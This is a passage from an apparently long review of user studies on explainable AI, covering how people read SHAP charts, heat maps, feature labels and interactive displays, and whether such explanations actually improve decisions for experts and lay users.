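Asking people whether an explanation helped may not reveal this kind of harm, just as asking whether they understand a model doesn't reveal how well they can predict its output. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, and the highlights made people more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

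### Decisions about defendants and forests

A reader who already has views on a subject can compare them with the model's reasons. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested how much this matters by running the same experiment on two subjects. In one version, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject.

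Participants made 32 predictions each. They gave their own answer, saw the model's and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could tell when the model had changed someone's mind. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups each saw one of four kinds:

- how important each feature was to the model
- how much each feature contributed to the prediction in question
- similar cases from the data
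- a counterfactual explanation

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contributions, which most resemble a local SHAP chart, met more of the three aims than the other explanations did. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree, although they resemble the explanations people give each other.

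This result suggests that feature scores can help some people who aren't engineers, and why they often fail lay users. Someone who doesn't know where spruce grows can't tell whether a score for altitude makes sense. But people can feel familiar with a subject and still be wrong about it, so someone with mistaken beliefs about reoffending could reject good advice because the reasons looked wrong. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so comparing them isn't enough to show that familiarity made the difference.

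The apartment, Airbnb and forest experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and their models made predictions from small tables of data. These experiments are better evidence about bar charts and multipliers, which developers still use, than about how people rely on current AI systems. A more accurate model makes fewer errors for people to catch, and the remaining errors may be harder to recognise.

### The average benefit over advice alone

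A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, which makes it less sensitive to the quirks of any one task. The three described here measure effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, only some of which included explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which tested explanations. The comparisons differ greatly in what can be attributed to the explanation.

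| Comparison | Source | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice, explained or not, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with explained advice against person alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Person with explained advice against person with unexplained advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person with AI advice against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

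When a company gives its staff a model with explanations and sees their work improve, it is comparing explained advice with no advice, as in the second row. Most of that improvement probably comes from the model's advice, because adding an explanation to the advice brings a gain of only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person without advice about 64% of the time, but would outscore someone with unexplained advice only about 53% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if there were no effect.

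Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, based partly on whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups at random. The gain over unexplained advice was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk studies, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. Feature scores, including highlighting, did slightly better than average, with a gain of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

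Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers, so the analysis can't show whether explanations help someone contest a decision or learn something over months. The figures are also averages. Five of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice accounted for most of the variation beyond chance, though the average was almost the same without them, at 0.10.

The bottom row of the table shows that people with AI advice typically did worse than the better of the person or the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people advised by the AI reached only 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Whether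 the advice came with an explanation made no significant difference to how advised people compared with the better of the two alone, or with unaided people.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute part of this disappointing record to the design of the experiments. They reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the right answers. People who never learn whether a prediction was correct have little chance to find out which explanations accompany bad advice. Participants who received explanations without feedback did worse than the better of person and model alone (g = −0.31), whereas g was +0.30 when they received both.

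The positive figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and it comes from only 24 results. No study in the set randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The people who saw the bathroom multiplier had received feedback beforehand on the true prices of ten apartments, but this did not prepare them for an apartment unlike those ten.

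### Heat maps in a factory and a hospital task

The most favourable evidence comes from two experiments with domain experts doing realistic work, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, from 0 to 100, for how likely a defect or lesion was. In each experiment, one of the two conditions added a heat map, which highlighted the suspicious part of the board or the region of the X-ray that most affected the score.

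| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed, so guessing scores 50%. The heat maps raised it by 7.7 points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists, without slowing either group. Nearly three-quarters of the factory workers with heat maps beat the model's own 95.6%. The comparison groups received the same advice without an explanation, so these gains are more impressive than gains over unaided people would be.

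The radiologists improved with heat maps because they raised fewer false alarms, not because they found more lesions. The published averages imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, up from about 68%. They also overruled slightly fewer of the model's mistakes, so their accuracy rose partly for the same reason as the more trusting loan officer's.

In both experiments, most of the gain came from people following the model when it was right. Based on its accuracy figures, the model misclassified only five circuit boards and five X-rays. With a heat map, workers accepted about ten more correct predictions on average and overruled only 0.5 more wrong ones. Because the 96.9% in the table depends on so few pictures, it is weaker evidence that heat maps expose a model's errors than it appears.

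When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with non-experts from a crowdsourcing site, heat maps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers. This counts against the view that importance scores are inherently too technical for lay users.

In both tasks, people could check the highlighted region for themselves. A factory worker could look at the marked corner of a circuit board, compare it with the picture provided of a faultless board, and see whether a component was missing. The worker didn't need to know how the model had produced the heat map or what its colours measured. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer, which most explanations don't.

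This would also explain the radiologists' mixed results. A radiologist can examine a highlighted shadow and dismiss a false alarm, but a heat map is little help in finding a lesion that the model missed, and this model missed two of the seven. However, Senoner and colleagues did not compare regions that people could check with regions they could not. Workers had only about ten seconds per picture, so the heat maps may have helped just by showing them where to look first.

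A bar chart explaining a loan decision allows a much more limited check. It can reveal an error in the bank's records, but if the records are right, no one can confirm from the applicant's file that a missed payment should count for 25 points or that this applicant will default.

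## Does the fault lie with readers, explanations or developers?

Non-experts might fail with SHAP charts and attention maps because they lack an engineer's training, because the explanations mislead almost anyone, or because the developers who choose them don't know what their readers need. Critics who call these explanations tools for engineers imply that the problem is training. If so, people with that training should read the charts well, and teaching everyone else should close the gap.

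### Faults that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools, SHAP and InterpretML. InterpretML fits a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and predicts by adding up the curves' values. Its charts therefore show the model itself, whereas SHAP's charts summarise a model that is too complicated to draw.

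The researchers interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise using census data on which American adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists worked through the exercise after receiving a printed tutorial, six with InterpretML and five with SHAP. The questions pointed towards each problem, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it.

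| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal workers three labels with the same meaning | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Sorted weekly working hours into four crude bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model based on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
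| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model after showing 20 of its errors | 8 |

People could notice the last two problems through general caution, without finding anything odd in a chart. Participants noticed the four faults in the data in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The false ages made the model's predictions jump at 38, and the chart showed the jump. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. The chart accurately showed a false pattern the model had learned, and the participant treated the chart as evidence about the world. Nobody did the exercise without charts, so we can't tell whether the tools helped or hindered people in finding faults.

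Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with at least some experience of machine learning. Each saw charts from one of the two tools, chosen at random. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards using it.

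Few respondents knew what the scores measured, although they all had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on a local explanation, and another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description. More than half got it wrong, often because they thought the score was the model's prediction. For global charts, 1.9% described the axis accurately.

Some people trusted the tools because they were popular. One participant in the exercise said they did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that the tool showed them "for a reason". Engineers can defer to a chart much as a bank customer might, and they may be further reassured because their colleagues use it.

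### How much does background help?

The same survey contains good evidence that training matters. Respondents who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Together with other measures of background, these differences accounted for about 27% of the variation in accuracy. More experienced people were also less willing to deploy the model. The survey excluded complete beginners, so it may understate how far they lag behind practitioners.

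But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who choose to work in machine learning may have differed from others before any training. Experience didn't guarantee good judgement. A respondent with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in a set of rearranged charts.

The choice of tool also mattered. People who saw InterpretML's charts answered more questions correctly than people who saw SHAP's, felt more confident that they understood the charts, and found the task less demanding. People were assigned to a tool at random, so differences in background are unlikely to explain this result. Differences between the models may also have contributed, because the two tools explained different models, although the models were almost equally accurate.

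Other studies are mixed on whether background helps. Collaris and colleagues found that people who claimed more knowledge of AI read SHAP plots slightly less accurately. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey of data scientists, because claiming to know about AI is different from building models every week. Knowing the subject matter doesn't replace practice with models, since medical experts found attention highlighting unhelpful and specialists in AI law struggled with SHAP charts.

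*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence that training helps. Its tool displays LIME scores and two versions of SHAP side by side, with squares showing how many of the model's rules involve each range of a feature's values. A large square doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the prediction, so users have to distinguish two kinds of importance. Three specialists tried the tool on a model of weather data. The two visualisation experts, who knew feature scores well, connected the rules to the scores more easily than the third participant, a specialist in meteorological data.

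One person's difficulty is weak evidence about domain experts in general. The visualisation experts did not find everything clear either. When asked whether they understood why the model had made a prediction, one of the three participants agreed and two were unsure, so at least one visualisation expert was unsure. All three said the display was better at showing which features mattered than why the model had reached its answer.

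Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, compared the opinions of AI experts and other people directly. Their model predicts a breast cancer patient's risk of arm lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy. Thirty people rated three presentations of its output for four realistic patients:

- the raw rules that the model had applied
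- a radar chart, which shows the weight of each risk factor as a spike
- a list of risk factors with percentages

People rated the raw rules as clearly less interpretable and less useful than the chart or the list. The ratings of AI experts and other participants did not differ significantly. This fits the view that a poor presentation is poor for everyone, but a null result from 30 people is weak evidence. The paper doesn't report how many people were in each group. Even with 15 experts and 15 others, a simple comparison would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about one standard deviation. The ratings also measure how interpretable people found the output rather than how well they understood it, so the experts might have understood it much better and still given it the same score.

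### Trust in numbers that nobody explained

Training may also change why people trust an explanation without making their trust better founded. For *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people from a crowdsourcing site who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The two groups were similar in age and education level.

Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but described them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its next move, and one displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much reward each possible action would eventually bring. The robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers show which action it will take but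 not why.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it more intelligent. The other group preferred the announcing robot to the one with the numbers on every quality except intelligence, for which they had no clear favourite among the three.

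The two groups gave different reasons for being impressed by the numbers. Many AI students took them as a sign of a logical method and expected to use them to find faults, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant. Only a small minority worked out that the highest number marked the chosen action. Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them. One wrote that "because I could not understand" the robot's output, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

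These results don't carry over directly to SHAP. A SHAP bar chart names its features, while the researchers left the Q-values unlabelled to see how people would interpret them. The study also measured impressions, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to have an AI background. But it does suggest that people who can't follow an explanation may take its difficulty as evidence that the system is clever, rather than ignoring it or complaining. A bank could then hand out charts for years without learning that people couldn't read them.

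Ehsan and colleagues suggest showing people without an AI background examples of impressive-looking but meaningless numbers, and training AI students on cases in which the numbers are wrong. These lessons would aim to teach people to question numbers as well as work with them. The researchers did not test either proposal.

### Developers writing for other developers

Miller and colleagues warned in 2017 that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people with technical training are told to write explanations for someone else. Their 124 participants were taking a graduate course on building machine-learning software, and most had some work experience as software engineers or data scientists.

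The task was to explain a hypothetical smartphone app that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The app rates the disease's severity from 0 to 4 from a picture of the retina and the patient's age and sex. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and people's homes. Participants had attended two lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, which also briefly covered the needs of different audiences. They then spent about eight hours designing web pages that explained the app as a whole and two individual results.

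Each participant received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either a single sentence or a detailed list of requirements. Some versions said the policy was meant to preserve people's dignity, some said it was meant to help people work with AI, and the rest gave no particular purpose. Every version asked for clear and accessible explanations. The detailed versions also required language that an American eighth-grader, aged about 13 or 14, could read.

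The researchers then checked what each participant had produced.

| Content of the explanations | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| A picture of the retina with important regions marked | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa, a technical measure of the model's accuracy | 79% |
| An account of individual results that a machine-learning expert could follow | 68% |
| Any discussion of the system's limitations | 31% |
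| Explanations that were clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

Most participants had chosen an audience without technical training: 81% included medical professionals among their intended readers, and 48% included patients. Yet many gave these readers a highlighted picture with no advice on how to interpret it. Abba Omar and colleagues had hoped for a plain statement of what the rating meant, a warning that it might be wrong, help deciding what to do next, and little else.

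The detailed policy led more participants to mention limitations and ways to report problems, but it made no detectable difference to how clear their explanations were. Participants were also poor judges of their own clarity. The researchers agreed with only two of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their language was accessible. This is a problem for laws that require "clear and meaningful explanations" and rely on developers to decide what that means.

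Abba Omar and colleagues describe four ways the explanations failed. A few participants misunderstood the methods, including one who printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Others wrote notes that only a fellow engineer could follow. Many offered the same explanation to nurses and patients, who need different things. Most also forgot how people would use the app. For instance, the model was least reliable when it gave a rating of 2, but most participants did not warn anyone to treat that rating with care.

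The researchers explain these failures using a theory of writing from the early 1980s, which says that inexperienced writers set simple goals at the start and do not revise them. The participants were trying both to convey a complex system and to be clear, and when these goals conflicted, they nearly always chose complexity. Some did not think writing was their job, and one argued that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead of documentation.

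The proposed remedy is to teach explanation as a form of writing. Students would list their goals, notice which ones conflict, write a draft for a particular reader and then revise it. They would visit clinics, interview nurses and patients, and test their drafts on a real user or at least a chatbot playing one. Medical schools similarly hire people to act as patients so that students can practise talking to them. The researchers did not test this remedy, so it remains a plausible idea.

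The experiment may exaggerate how badly companies do. Its participants knew little about the disease and worked alone, whereas *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes people in different roles negotiating how interpretable a company's models should be. A nurse or a technical writer on the team might have caught many of these faults. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves, without asking nurses or patients, and acknowledged that they might be harsher critics than ordinary users. Still, more lenient judges would have had to rate a great many explanations differently to raise the 2% figure to a respectable level.

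### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

If developers can't imagine a reader, they could ask one, but few published papers report doing so. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI with a librarian's help. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", which returned 253 papers. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

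The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues did not check the roughly 18,000 papers that lacked the phrases, and their search terms left out the common phrase "user study", so a paper that described its experiment only that way would have counted as untested. They point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers that tested explanations on people, the share would be only 7%. Earlier surveys found a share of about a fifth, which is probably a better guide to what researchers do, but that still leaves most explanation methods untested on the people they are meant for.

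A more reliable result is that 46% of the 237 papers the researchers examined reported no test on people, though all of them used words that suggested one. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test, or treated it as obvious that a short or plain-language explanation would be clear. Others used human data to train the system but never asked anyone to read its explanations.

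The tests researchers did run were often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many relied on college students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Tests like these can't show whether a reader has confidently misunderstood a chart.

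### What each answer predicts

The three answers can all be partly true, but they predict different results from the same repairs.

| Where the fault lies | What should help | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Teaching people how the scores work | Giving the same scores to data scientists, who should already cope |
| Explanations | Changing what the display shows or how it shows it | Training people to read a chart that lacks the information they need |
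| Developers | Testing drafts on the intended readers and revising them | Inventing more methods without such tests |

Lack of training causes some misreading but can't be the main cause. People with more machine-learning experience tend to read explanations better, yet most data scientists in the survey couldn't say what a SHAP or GAM score measured. A bank that trained every loan officer to their level should expect fewer errors, but still many, and it couldn't train every applicant. The best evidence on training would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to lessons and then asked them questions with known answers. Kaur and colleagues offered everyone in their studies of data scientists a tutorial, so the results show that a short tutorial isn't enough, but not how much it helped.

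The case against the explanations is stronger. People with similar backgrounds did better with one tool than another, and AI experts and other people both preferred factor lists and radar charts to raw rules. Some of the faults also lie in what the numbers mean. Even a trained applicant cannot work out from the +20 for low income how much an adequate income would reduce the risk. Training would help the applicant avoid drawing a conclusion from that number, which is an improvement, but they would still need a different explanation to find out what to change.

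Developers' habits help to explain why these faults persist. The participants who designed the eye-screening pages mostly chose methods already available in software libraries, then described them in terms they understood themselves. If companies work this way, a better method will not help much until someone checks whether the intended readers can use it. Stricter rules about clear language are unlikely to be enough on their own, given how little the detailed policy achieved.

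Testing also has limits. LIME's developers ran several experiments with people, yet readers still struggled with its charts years later. To catch the errors that matter, a bank would have to show applicants its chart, ask what they would change, and check what the model would predict after those changes. This test would reveal the misreading of the +20 within an afternoon, but the bank would still have to find something better to replace the chart.

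## Does redesigning the display of scores help?

A bank whose applicants misread a SHAP chart can keep the scores and change how it presents them. Swapping one SHAP plot for another helped readers little, but the bank could also rename the features, add notes, let people try out changes, or offer the same information in a non-visual form. Users tend to like such additions, but there is less evidence that they understand more as a result. The clearest gain came when people could change a model's inputs and see how its decision changed.

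### Features that mean nothing to the reader

A label such as "missed payment" can be useful even to someone who ignores its score. But if the label were "DLQ_90 = 1", the applicant couldn't use the score, however clearly the chart displayed it.

Feature labels can confuse users even when they are written in plain English. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe five projects in which they explained models to domain experts. In one, social workers decided whether to investigate reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a linear model with more than 400 features. People had chosen the features by hand and worded them in ordinary language, but one label still read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust concerned the features, not the model or the type of explanation.

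The researchers list properties that a feature may need before people can use it, depending on their task. The table shows six of them.

| Property | What the reader can do | A feature that lacks it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Recognise the words or codes in the name | "x12" | Write out the name |
| Human-worded | Take in the phrase without decoding it | "The child has siblings: FALSE" | "The child has no siblings" |
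| Understandable | Reason about the quantity | The logarithm of humidity | Humidity itself |
| Meaningful | See why it might affect the outcome | Parents' missing birth dates as a sign of lower risk | None that involves only wording |
| Trackable | Trace the value to the original data | An average heart rate on its own | Show the full heart-rate record too |
| Simulatable | Recalculate the value | "Test grade over time" | State the formula |

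Developers often remove these properties when they prepare data. Many models accept only numbers, so developers turn a category such as type of job into a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each job (one-hot encoding). They also fill gaps in the data with averages, which readers may mistake for real measurements. Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing the encoding and marking the filled gaps before anyone sees an explanation. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced software that makes such conversions and reported studies that found the software's explanations more useful than those of existing systems.

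Undoing an encoding also means merging the encoded columns' scores. SHAP scores can be added, but the sum may differ from the score the whole feature would have received. When the bank's data contained the missed payment twice, the two columns scored about +23.3 in total, compared with +25 for a single column.

The problem in the "meaningful" row of the table needs a different fix. One domain expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents had lowered a family's predicted risk, and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child. The developers could investigate the pattern or retrain the model without the feature. If they only removed the feature from the chart, the model would still use it.

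This advice comes from the researchers' experience, not from experiments comparing the old labels with new ones. It also doesn't address misreadings of the numbers, since "low income +20" is already readable and in everyday words.

### Asking people which features they understand

Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that had measured interpretability directly in a user study. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues have since developed a questionnaire to measure this, described in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025). People rate their agreement from 1 to 5 with eight statements about a numerical feature, or nine about a categorical one. Most are about the feature itself, such as "I know what this feature measures". The last three are about whether the feature is important for the outcome, whether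 a model should use it and whether its influence is fair.

The researchers recruited 1,440 people, who each rated three of nine features, including credit score and total cholesterol. They used half of the sample to group the questionnaire's statements and the other half to confirm the grouping. This is good evidence that people answer the questionnaire consistently, but not that they know what they say they know. Nobody had to define cholesterol or judge whether a particular reading was high. Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as grasping a concept well enough to explain it to someone else, but people filling in the questionnaire never have to explain anything. In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, having to explain something made people lower their ratings of how well they understood it.

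Averaging the answers to the statements about fairness with the rest can also mislead a developer. A loan applicant may know exactly what a postcode is but object to the bank using it, and the average would then make the postcode look hard to understand.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used such averages to choose features before training a model. The model then depends on the features in its explanations, whereas it would still use the difficult ones if the developer only hid them. One dataset concerned customers who might leave a phone company, and the other used body measurements to predict whether someone smokes. From the ten most predictive features in each, the researchers kept the five that people rated easiest, then compared the resulting models with models that used the five most predictive features.

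The change in accuracy was small, ranging from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.2 across two types of model and both datasets. The average difficulty of the features fell by 0.30 to 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the ratings came from only 54 people, about 14 for each feature, and some were surprising. "Partner" in the phone data and "hearing (left)" in the medical data were rated hardest, even though the words are familiar. The researchers suspect that people didn't know how the values were measured.

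The new explanations can still present one fact as two features with opposite effects, a fault caused by one-hot encoding. In one example, a customer's two-year contract counts as a reason to expect them to stay, while the fact that it isn't month-to-month counts as a reason to expect them to leave. Rossberg and colleagues judged the explanations by eye and were still working on a test with users.

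### Scoring phrases instead of words

With text, the developer first has to decide what counts as a feature. Most methods score each word separately, so "no more problems" gets three scores and the reader has to guess how they fit together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user mark the phrases to score. The tool removes random combinations of phrases and asks a language model for ten responses to each altered text. It then counts the responses that contain a chosen answer, such as "no", and uses the counts to estimate Shapley values.

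In their worked example, a language model advises a customer against a restaurant. When whole sentences were scored, the highest scores went to the review's description of the only dish, steak tartare, and to the customer's dislike of raw meat. The user wanted to know whether the lack of other dishes had affected the advice, so they split the sentences into phrases and found that "signature and only dish" mattered. The tool also measures faithfulness by removing or restoring the highest-scoring phrases first and recording how quickly the answer changes. Splitting the sentences into phrases raised this measure from 0.77 to 0.96.

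Ten people who had never worked with feature scores used the tool to explain a model's answers. The four without machine-learning experience rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the other six. They were at least as positive about how much it helped them understand the model, rating it 6.3 compared with 5.8. Four AI specialists then compared the ten people's explanations with those of two automatic methods. They chose the people's explanations as the most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 28% and 8% for the automatic ones.

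These opinions come from very few people, all of them specialists, so the study can't show whether phrases help a lay reader. Most lay users also have no reason to divide up a text themselves. A developer could do it for them, but might keep regrouping words until the result looks sensible. The faithfulness measure would expose a division that misrepresents the model, but the developer could still pick the most flattering of several equally faithful ones.

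### Notes and controls around an insurance price

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) ran the best test of additions to ordinary SHAP scores, in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. Participants saw a car-insurance price for a fictional customer, Marianne, who shares her car with her 21-year-old daughter. They had to advise Marianne about the explanation. A card for each feature showed its SHAP score, in green if the feature lowered the price and red if it raised it.

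The researchers tested two additions. The first was a set of contextual notes. Text above the cards explained how the model estimates a price, which information it uses and how to read the cards. On each card, an actuary (a specialist in insurance risk) explained how that feature can affect prices in general. An extra card said that the model doesn't use gender, although customers have to provide it.

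The other addition was a set of interactive options. Participants could sort the cards by the size of the effect, by whether the customer could change the feature, or by topic. They could also open a page of prices for other values of a feature. In one example, the current car cost €187.22 to insure, and the pages listed prices from €143.91 to €236.81 for other models. A note warned that these prices were only illustrative, because a different car would also differ in value and other details.

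The analysis covered 80 people aged 18 to 35 who knew little about AI or insurance. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the page. Participants could still see the page while they marked 22 statements as true, false or "don't know". They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cards | 14.37 | 3.65 |
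| Contextual notes | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Interactive options | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Guessing true or false at random would give an average of 11 correct answers, so people with plain cards had learned something, but not a great deal. People who saw either of the two versions with notes averaged 1.15 more correct answers than people who saw the two without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 2.4 extra answers, so the notes may have helped a fair amount or not at all. The interactive options showed no benefit, and people who had them scored about half a point lower on average.

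Satisfaction rose with each addition, by 0.72 points for the notes (p = .0003) and 0.42 points for the interactive options (p = .03). Bove and colleagues had expected the combination to bring a benefit beyond the two separate effects, but found no evidence of one for either outcome.

If the notes improved quiz results, participants may have looked up the answers in them. The quiz asked which information affected Marianne's price, whether a feature raised or lowered it, and whether the same feature might affect someone else differently, and some of the notes covered these points. Helping people find answers is a legitimate job for an explanation, but it achieves less than teaching them what a SHAP score means. The study was also too small to separate the effects of the three kinds of note.

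### Changing the inputs to an admissions model

An earlier experiment found that interaction does improve understanding. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how a linear model used 15 features to sort university applicants into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept. Most of the participants knew little or nothing about algorithms.

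A control group saw only a list of the features. The others either browsed fixed profiles of applicants or edited a profile and saw how the decision changed. Half of each group also saw a bar showing how the weighted features added up. The averages in the table are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

| Version | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
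|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable profile | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Editable profile and bar | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that interaction adds about two correct answers, but their baseline includes the control group. Each editable version led to 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers than its fixed counterpart, which is still a substantial improvement, and took people a little over four extra minutes. The bar increased correct answers by less and did not make people feel they understood more. None of the versions affected trust in the model, and some participants objected to a machine making such decisions at all.

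The quizzes probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the university admissions quiz, people had to predict decisions and say which change would most improve an applicant's chances, and editing a profile is direct practice for both. If people could still use the tool during the quiz, as the researchers' description of the timing suggests, they could even enter an applicant's details and read off the decision. In the insurance study, the plain cards already showed most of what people needed for the quiz. None of the quiz's three types of question covered what would happen to the price if Marianne changed something, so the interactive pages may have taught people things that it didn't test.

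The models also differed. In a linear model, a given increase in test score adds the same amount for every applicant, so people can learn the rule from a few trials. The insurance price was the product of two models' predictions, claim frequency and average claim cost, so a feature's effect in euros can depend on all the other features. The lenders in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues could also invent cases and see the predictions, but the model combined 100 decision trees, and they did only slightly better than chance. Trying out changes seems to teach people most when the model is simple enough that a few trials show how it behaves in general.

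Bove and colleagues also suggest that, because people regard insurance as an opaque industry, any insurer that reveals its workings may please them. This could explain the higher satisfaction, but not why interaction failed to improve understanding. The two studies do not conflict over satisfaction, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust instead.

Interactive pages also depend on people choosing the right things to look at. *Information That Matters* (2024) found that people affected by algorithmic decisions could select relevant information when given a set of questions to choose from. But it also found that blind spots and people's assessments of their own understanding can interfere. For example, a customer who wrongly thinks a red card settles the matter has no reason to open the page behind it.

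### Readers who can't see the chart

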